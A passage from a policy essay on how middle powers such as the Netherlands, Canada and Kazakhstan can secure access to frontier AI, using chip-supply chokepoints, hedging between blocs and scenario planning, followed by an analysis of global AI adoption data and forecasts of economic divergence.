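2. Companies run huge numbers of copies, which compress years of research into months.
3. The country in front gains weapons and cyber tools that its rivals can't resist, even if its lead is short.
4. Both great powers see this coming, put their labs under tight security and stop sharing the best models.

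In the *AI 2027* scenario, even the UK, a US ally, learns nothing about the systems that the leading American company uses internally. The company has agreed to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment.

The first two steps depend on continued returns to scale. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many lab leaders think AI could surpass people in every field within three to five years if those returns hold, while other researchers are more sceptical and unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. The third step seems weaker, because a country has to turn better software into military strength before its rival catches up. That takes factories and testing, and Chinese developers have so far followed within months. The fourth assumes that the leader can do without everyone else, but it still needs Dutch machines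 and Taiwanese factories. Leicht adds in *The Awareness Gap* that other advanced economies don't grasp how fast AI is moving and are using their position badly, so they may not behave as the great powers' plans assume.

The belief that AI will decide wars can influence policy even if it is wrong. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government with this belief will guard its best models even from third countries, while one that mainly wants market share will export them. The United States did both in June 2026, when it gathered signatures for an AI Opportunity Statement and cut off all foreigners' access to Fable 5.

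### What the laboratories offer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects a contest but proposes a role in it for other countries. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain a military lead. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful AI, but he is more worried about how they might use it on their own citizens. The essay also lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a danger, partly because their governments could seize the sites, so the Gulf states might find this version less attractive.

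OpenAI's offer is more commercial. Under OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, the company helps governments build data centres at home and adapts ChatGPT to local languages and public services. OpenAI also expects partners to invest in Stargate, and so in American computing capacity. Partners get local facilities and jobs, which a subscription alone doesn't provide.

Neither company can promise access if its own government objects. In its June statements, Anthropic accepts that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but asks for a transparent process set out in law and equal rules for all leading developers. That would make a cut-off more predictable, but it wouldn't give Canada or South Korea a say in the decision.

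### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Middle powers control several chokepoints in the supply of AI chips, which the great powers need. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they could block everyone else. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025. Japanese companies dominate several less visible steps, such as making the light-sensitive chemicals that ASML's machines need.

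Controlling a key part of the chip supply chain is much easier than using that control as leverage, first because American law reaches abroad. US rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and ASML builds its best machines' light sources in San Diego. If the Netherlands imposed an embargo, Washington could therefore halt much of ASML's business. Second, middle powers and the US depend on each other. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and a middle power that stopped the flow of parts to Nvidia would stop its own supply of Nvidia chips.

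Timing also favours Washington. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but a chip factory that can't buy new ASML machines can keep running the ones it has. Withholding memory chips would hurt sooner, but South Korea would have to do it, and American troops help to defend South Korea. They also help to defend Japan, and Taiwan relies on American weapons.

A country that threatens to withhold exports also risks pushing its customers to find substitutes. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens, including hydrogen fluoride. Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. An ASML machine would take far longer to replace than hydrogen fluoride, but a threat to withhold it would give every customer a reason to start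 developing alternatives.

Winter-Levy nevertheless considers chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation that a middle power wants to avoid. It prefers to make the mutual dependence more visible, so that all sides have a reason for restraint. The two positions are fairly close, because Winter-Levy wants to make the United States reluctant to cut a country off, and a supplier can achieve some of that without threatening anyone. Holding a chokepoint without threatening to use it seems right for ordinary times, but that leaves open what the Netherlands or South Korea should do if Washington cuts them off anyway.

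Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, looks for bottlenecks downstream, in sectors that AI progress depends on to have real-world effects. A country with such a sector would share in the growth and gain bargaining power. But nobody yet knows which sectors will be bottlenecks.

### Testing, hosting and custom

The UK controls no chokepoint in the chip supply chain, but its AI Security Institute is one of the few public bodies that can test frontier models in depth. It helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and tested Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. This work gives British officials early knowledge of what is coming and gives developers expert criticism. Britain has also tried to organise other states. In 2023 it held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration.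 A year later its institute helped to found an international network of similar bodies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Shared testing is a fairly cheap way for them to start working together.

The institute is a limited bargaining asset. The order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for those who had tested the model. The United States has its own testing body and could manage without the British one, though perhaps less well.

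Forethought, a research organisation, suggests three ways to deter a cut-off. A country can host secure data centres for American labs in return for guaranteed access, use so much frontier AI that the labs can't afford to lose it as a customer, or buy shares in the labs. Each would give the labs a reason to resist an order from Washington. Anthropic already had such a reason in June, when hundreds of millions of people were using its model. It disagreed with the order publicly but still complied the same day. So heavy use probably does more to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. Hosting at least gives a government some physical control over the data centre, though not over its owner.

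The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects a proposal by Leicht that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra thinks this would deepen Europe's capture by American companies, and doubts that frontier models are the source of all value. Her objection is strongest where a cheaper model is good enough. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue by contrast that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. But a country that succeeds at this has more to lose if its supplier withdraws access.

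### Joining both blocs

Kazakhstan has tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China. In June 2026 its AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later to Shanghai to make the country a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan has gained from both sides, through an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia and a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which both powers want. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such states "swing countries". China in particular has to court them, because it lacks the United States' network of allies.

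Washington may not tolerate this for long. In August, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft calls Pax Silica a commitment and rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) presents this as a warning against also joining the Chinese group. Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so the wording could also cover a joint project of Europe, Japan and South Korea.

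Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. But by October the department was saying publicly that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" leaves room for some engagement, so a country could probably attend Chinese meetings and download Chinese models. Accepting Chinese chips or standards would be riskier. The department may tolerate more from Kazakhstan than from other countries because of its minerals.

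### Carnegie's four scenarios

Governments have to choose among these options before they know how AI will develop. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that governments consider two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, which is the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Together these give four scenarios. The Chokepoint World row, including its strategy, follows Carnegie's description, while the other three rows are interpretations based on the scenarios' names and the two variables.

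| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position that makes the United States reluctant to cut the country off |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place in the top tier while there is time |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt cheap models quickly and reorganise firms and public services around them |
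| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Spend on skills and adoption, and switch suppliers freely |

In Chokepoint World, compute drives large gains, American labs learn to prevent distillation and protect their research, and export controls keep China short of chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Allied government agencies might still get some access, but the public would get very little.

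Winter-Levy concedes that the variables aren't independent, because heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and raise the premium. The premium also differs by task, as Kimi K3's weak hacking results showed. A country could therefore be in Chokepoint World for cyber defence and in Transform or Die for office work.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses different variables for Europe: whether models become interchangeable, and how much capital a developer needs. One possible outcome is a market like crude oil, where the product is the same everywhere but only giant companies can afford to produce it. Carnegie's frontier premium would be small in that market, but a few suppliers could still control access. A government using Carnegie's table should therefore also consider how many companies could supply it with AI at scale.

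ASML gives the Netherlands a chokepoint, which is the country's best protection in Chokepoint World. In that case, the government should seek written guarantees of access to frontier models in return for the export controls it already coordinates with Washington. It has refused to license ASML's most advanced machines for China since 2019, so it can cite that record without making a threat. In Tiered Access, it should make the same request, but less urgently. If the premium is small, ASML still earns money from every chip factory but does little to help Dutch hospitals and firms use AI. Protecting ASML's lead makes sense in all four cases, while funding for AI adoption matters most in two of them.

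Canada has researchers, minerals and plenty of electricity, but nothing in the chip supply chain that others couldn't replace. Chokepoint World is its worst case. Canada could host American data centres on condition that Canadian users keep their access, and coordinate with the Dutch, Japanese and Koreans, who have more to bargain with. It should also keep a good open-weight model running on hardware in Canada, and practise switching essential services to it. If the premium turns out to be small, that fallback becomes the everyday system and little of the money spent on it is wasted.

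## Turning AI into economic growth

A country can have secure access to good models and still get little growth from them, because the gains come only when firms and public bodies change how they work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a technology widely matters more for national power than inventing it. If Ding is right, the American lead in chips and models is weaker evidence of future power than it seems.

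### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. The gains take decades to arrive and go mainly to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy. To do this, a country needs many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to a mill or a railway. Ding calls this skill infrastructure, and rejects the view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and keeping the profits.

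One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the best chemists and, by 1913, made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes, while American chemistry was well behind. But American factories took up machine tools that cut metal into interchangeable parts, first for guns and sewing machines and later for bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies standardised screw threads, so methods that worked in one industry could spread to others. The United States pulled ahead of both Britain and Germany. It also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, so the case can't show how much of the lead came from diffusion.

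The theory is about great powers, so it is of limited use to small states. Widespread use of AI multiplies the economy a country already has, so Singapore could lead the world in AI use for a generation and still not become a great power. But it could get much richer, and a group of mid-sized economies that used AI better than the United States could shrink the American lead.

AI may not follow the same pattern as machine tools. A British firm could buy or copy an American lathe, and the US government couldn't disable it afterwards, whereas in June 2026 a single order cut off every foreign customer from Anthropic's best models. If the US government withheld the best AI permanently, other countries could only spread less capable models through their economies. That may not matter much while open-weight models catch up within months, since most firms have yet to make full use of last year's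 models.

Ding's theory probably holds if AI progress stays gradual, but it is a poor guide if AI sharply accelerates its own development. Its mechanism works over decades, and a laboratory whose models did most of its research might gain more in two years than its rivals gained from twenty years of adopting the technology. The laboratory would still need factories and customers to turn its discoveries into output.

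### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes some of the broadest estimates of AI use, based on a method explained in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The company starts with Windows computers whose owners share usage data and calculates the share used to visit ChatGPT, DeepSeek or a similar service, leaving out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use a month. It multiplies that share by the estimated proportion of working-age people who have a computer or tablet. It then scales the result up to include phones, assuming that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic. The estimates published in late 2025 were 59% of working-age people in the UAE and Singapore and 15% worldwide.

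The method is least reliable in the poorest countries. Few people there own computers, so the estimates depend mostly on the assumption about phones, and the formula sets a minimum of 10% for the computer-ownership factor. Countries with little traffic get a regional average, which is why Nigeria and Ghana both have exactly 8.71%. Ranking one poor country against another therefore means little, but errors of this kind could hardly produce the gap between Nigeria and Singapore. Data for China, Russia and Iran are also thin.

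By the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, including 73.3% in the UAE and 64.3% in Singapore, according to a September 2026 report on Microsoft's newest figures by the Thai newswire RYT9. The rest of the top ten are Ireland, France, Norway, Spain, New Zealand, the UK, the Netherlands and Qatar. The United States ranks 21st at 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The leading countries all reached high rates of use without dominating frontier models, which fits Ding's view that inventing and using are separate skills.

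The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is growing in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the gap between the Global North and the Global South at 9.8 points in early 2025 and 10.6 later that year. By mid-2026 it was 12.6 points, with use at 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* described northern use as roughly double southern use, and the mid-2026 ratio was 1.8.

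Anthropic measures only the use of its own model, Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) takes a million conversations and divides each country's share of them by its share of working-age people. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. The index counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can raise a small country's score. It also misses use through business software, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

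| Country | Population (rounded) | GDP per head | AI use, Misra and colleagues | Claude index, Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6m | $84,700 | 58.6% | 4.57 |
| Israel | 10m | $52,600 | 33.9% | 7 |
| New Zealand | 5m | $48,300 | 37.6% | 4.05 |
| Canada | 41m | $53,400 | 33.5% | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 280m | $4,900 | 11.7% | 0.36 |
| India | 1.45bn | $2,500 | 14.2% | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 230m | $1,600 | 8.7% (regional average) | 0.2 |
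| Rwanda | 14m | $1,000 | 6.1% | – |

AI use follows income far more closely than population. Singapore and Rwanda are both small, but Singapore's rate of use is almost ten times Rwanda's, and India's rate is no higher than the world average despite its huge population. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and AI use. For Claude, Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per head went with 0.7% more use per person, so a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much per person.

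Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income doesn't explain the differences in adoption among middle-income countries. Microsoft's estimates also include exceptions to the link between income and adoption. Jordan's adoption rate, at 25%, was nearly level with that of Germany, which is twelve times as rich, and Japan's was slightly below the Philippines'. A middle-income country's government seems to have some room to raise adoption above what the country's income predicts.

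People in poorer countries appear to use the AI access they have productively. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, classified 2024 conversations with a free Microsoft chatbot from 227 countries. In poorer countries, a larger share of conversations was for school and paid work, and a smaller share was for leisure, than in richer ones. These early adopters were probably not typical of their countries. Many wrote in English, especially where models handled the local language badly, which suggests that people who didn't know English were missing out. Newer models may have eased that problem.

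### Is access the obstacle?

Microsoft's researchers think the main barrier in poor countries is getting online. In the 15 least-connected economies that they could measure separately, only 9% of working-age people used AI, but the rate among people with internet access was 23%, slightly above the 20% elsewhere. This is encouraging, but people already online in a country such as Zambia are probably richer and better educated than those who aren't. Dividing a rough estimate by a small online population can also give strange results, such as 55% of people online in Burundi using AI.

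In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) see putting AI to use as a bigger obstacle than getting access to it. They compare AI to the tractors that sub-Saharan Africa imported, which often stood idle for lack of fuel, credit or repair shops. AI models arrive faster than tractors, but a firm still needs reliable data, capable managers and workers who can check the output.

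Their evidence comes from 1,097 five-year periods in different countries' histories. They sorted countries into four groups by capital, then did the same for skills and for total factor productivity, the output that capital and skills don't explain. Countries took an average of 16 years to leave the bottom group for capital, 32 for skills and 44 for productivity. So countries have found it easier to acquire machines and schooling than to combine them well. Countries with below-median skills took 79 years to leave the bottom productivity group, compared with 28 for those above the median.

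These estimated times depend on the method used. When Imam and Temple measured moves over ten years instead of five, the 44 years fell to 30. The link between skills and leaving the bottom group nearly disappeared once they controlled for a country's starting productivity and income, although skills were still associated with faster productivity growth. They treat schooling as a sign of broader strengths, such as good management and a competent state, and don't claim that it causes countries to leave the bottom group.

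A cheap tool can still help a great deal if it removes a specific local obstacle. In Kerala, India, fishermen quickly adopted mobile phones because the phones let them compare markets before deciding where to land their catch. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs.

### What economists predict

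In recent decades many poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones, which economists call convergence. AI could weaken this trend, according to several models. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti et al., 2025) models the world economy using three things about each country: how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Advanced economies do better on these measures, and AI's effect on their growth could be more than double its effect in low-income countries. In the model, better preparation and access narrow this gap but probably don't close it.

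Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poorer countries temporarily. They model small open economies with overlapping generations, in which older people live partly off capital and younger people off wages. Well-prepared rich countries adopt AI first and grow at once. Poorer countries adopt it later, and until they do, their growth suffers because capital becomes more expensive. Reforms that raise productivity and skills bring adoption forward. Although the gap is temporary in the model, it could last a long time.

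In Imam and Temple's scenarios, 48% of countries would be in the bottom productivity group after 100 years if countries kept moving between groups as they have in the past. The share would be 34% if AI made it easier for countries at every level to move up, and 55% if only countries that already had strong skills benefited. Imam and Temple chose these assumptions to show how the mechanism works, and attach no probabilities to them.

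The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) adds that AI can disrupt a country before the country adopts enough of it to benefit. For instance, a country might lose export work in call centres while its own firms still lack reliable internet. The agency sees this combination most clearly in Asia and the Pacific, where countries differ enormously in income and institutional quality.

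A study from October 2026 offers some evidence against these warnings. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two AI models rate 18,796 work tasks by how far an AI agent could take them over, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. They expected middle-income countries to use AI less than their mix of jobs would predict. Across 101 countries, the weighted ratings correlated closely with the use of Claude (0.86), and middle-income countries had no significantly larger shortfall than rich ones (p = 0.270). The task descriptions are American, and a non-significant result can't rule out a small shortfall.

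This weakens the idea that middle-income countries are failing to adopt a tool they could use. It doesn't make convergence much more likely, because richer and poorer countries have different kinds of jobs. Agents could take over at least part of the work in 48.7% of jobs in high-income countries but only 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm or do other physical work. Getting more farmers in countries like Ethiopia to use chatbots wouldn't change that. Better robots might, if poor countries could afford them.

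### Measured effects

Adoption figures measure use, and the models' growth estimates depend on assumptions, so neither shows that AI has already changed the income gap between countries. The best-measured effects come from much smaller settings. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. If the same pattern held between countries, AI would help poorer ones catch up.

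*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) reports a less hopeful result from an experiment in Kenya. Small-business owners who got an AI adviser over WhatsApp did no better on average than owners who got an ordinary business guide. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained some 15–20%, while those with weaker businesses did about 10% worse, partly because they asked for help with harder problems. The adviser ran on GPT-4, and current models would probably give better advice. Still, the two studies fit Imam and Temple's argument quite well. The support agents' employer had built the tool into a defined job, while the Kenyan owners had to work out for themselves what to do with the answers.

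### What poorer states ask for and are offered

Poorer governments mostly ask for money, training, computing capacity and a say in the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined. It proposed a network of training centres and a global fund for AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since set a target of $3 billion for such a fund, which is less than South Korea plans to spend on its frontier programme.

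The UN has been quicker to organize talks on AI than to provide funding. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that every member state can join. It scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit. These meetings give countries such as Rwanda and Laos a hearing that Pax Silica doesn't, but they can't oblige anyone to share chips or models.

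Small states have also tried to help one another. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* for a forum of 108 countries and presented it at the UN in September 2024. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) interprets the playbook as redefining sovereignty, so that small states gain control by pooling demand and talent instead of isolating themselves. Pooling demand could get them better prices and perhaps models that handle their languages. But members as unequal in wealth as Singapore and Rwanda have different needs, and Singapore can buy much of what Rwanda would have to ask others to provide.

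China offers open-weight models and a new organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The organisation began in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. Beijing presents it as a way to share AI with the Global South and build skills there.

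Beijing may want leverage as well as goodwill. A Chinese academic has advised the country to make its AI products indispensable abroad. Xi Jinping made a similar argument in a 2020 speech on supply chains in general, calling for tightening other countries' dependence on China to deter them from cutting it off. A poor country can still gain from a free model that also serves Chinese interests. Downloaded models give China little leverage, but Chinese cloud services, chips and maintenance contracts would make other countries much more dependent on it.

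So far, China has mainly delivered the models. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that DeepSeek gained ground in Africa in 2025, and Singapore has built recent versions of its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Both happened before the new organisation existed, so neither resulted from it. Yew and colleagues suggest a useful test for such foreign offers, measuring how much technology transfers to the host country, which they draw from the Middle East's experience with American and British oil companies. For a member of China's organisation, that would mean counting the local engineers who can run and adapt the models without Chinese help, and applying the same test to any American package.
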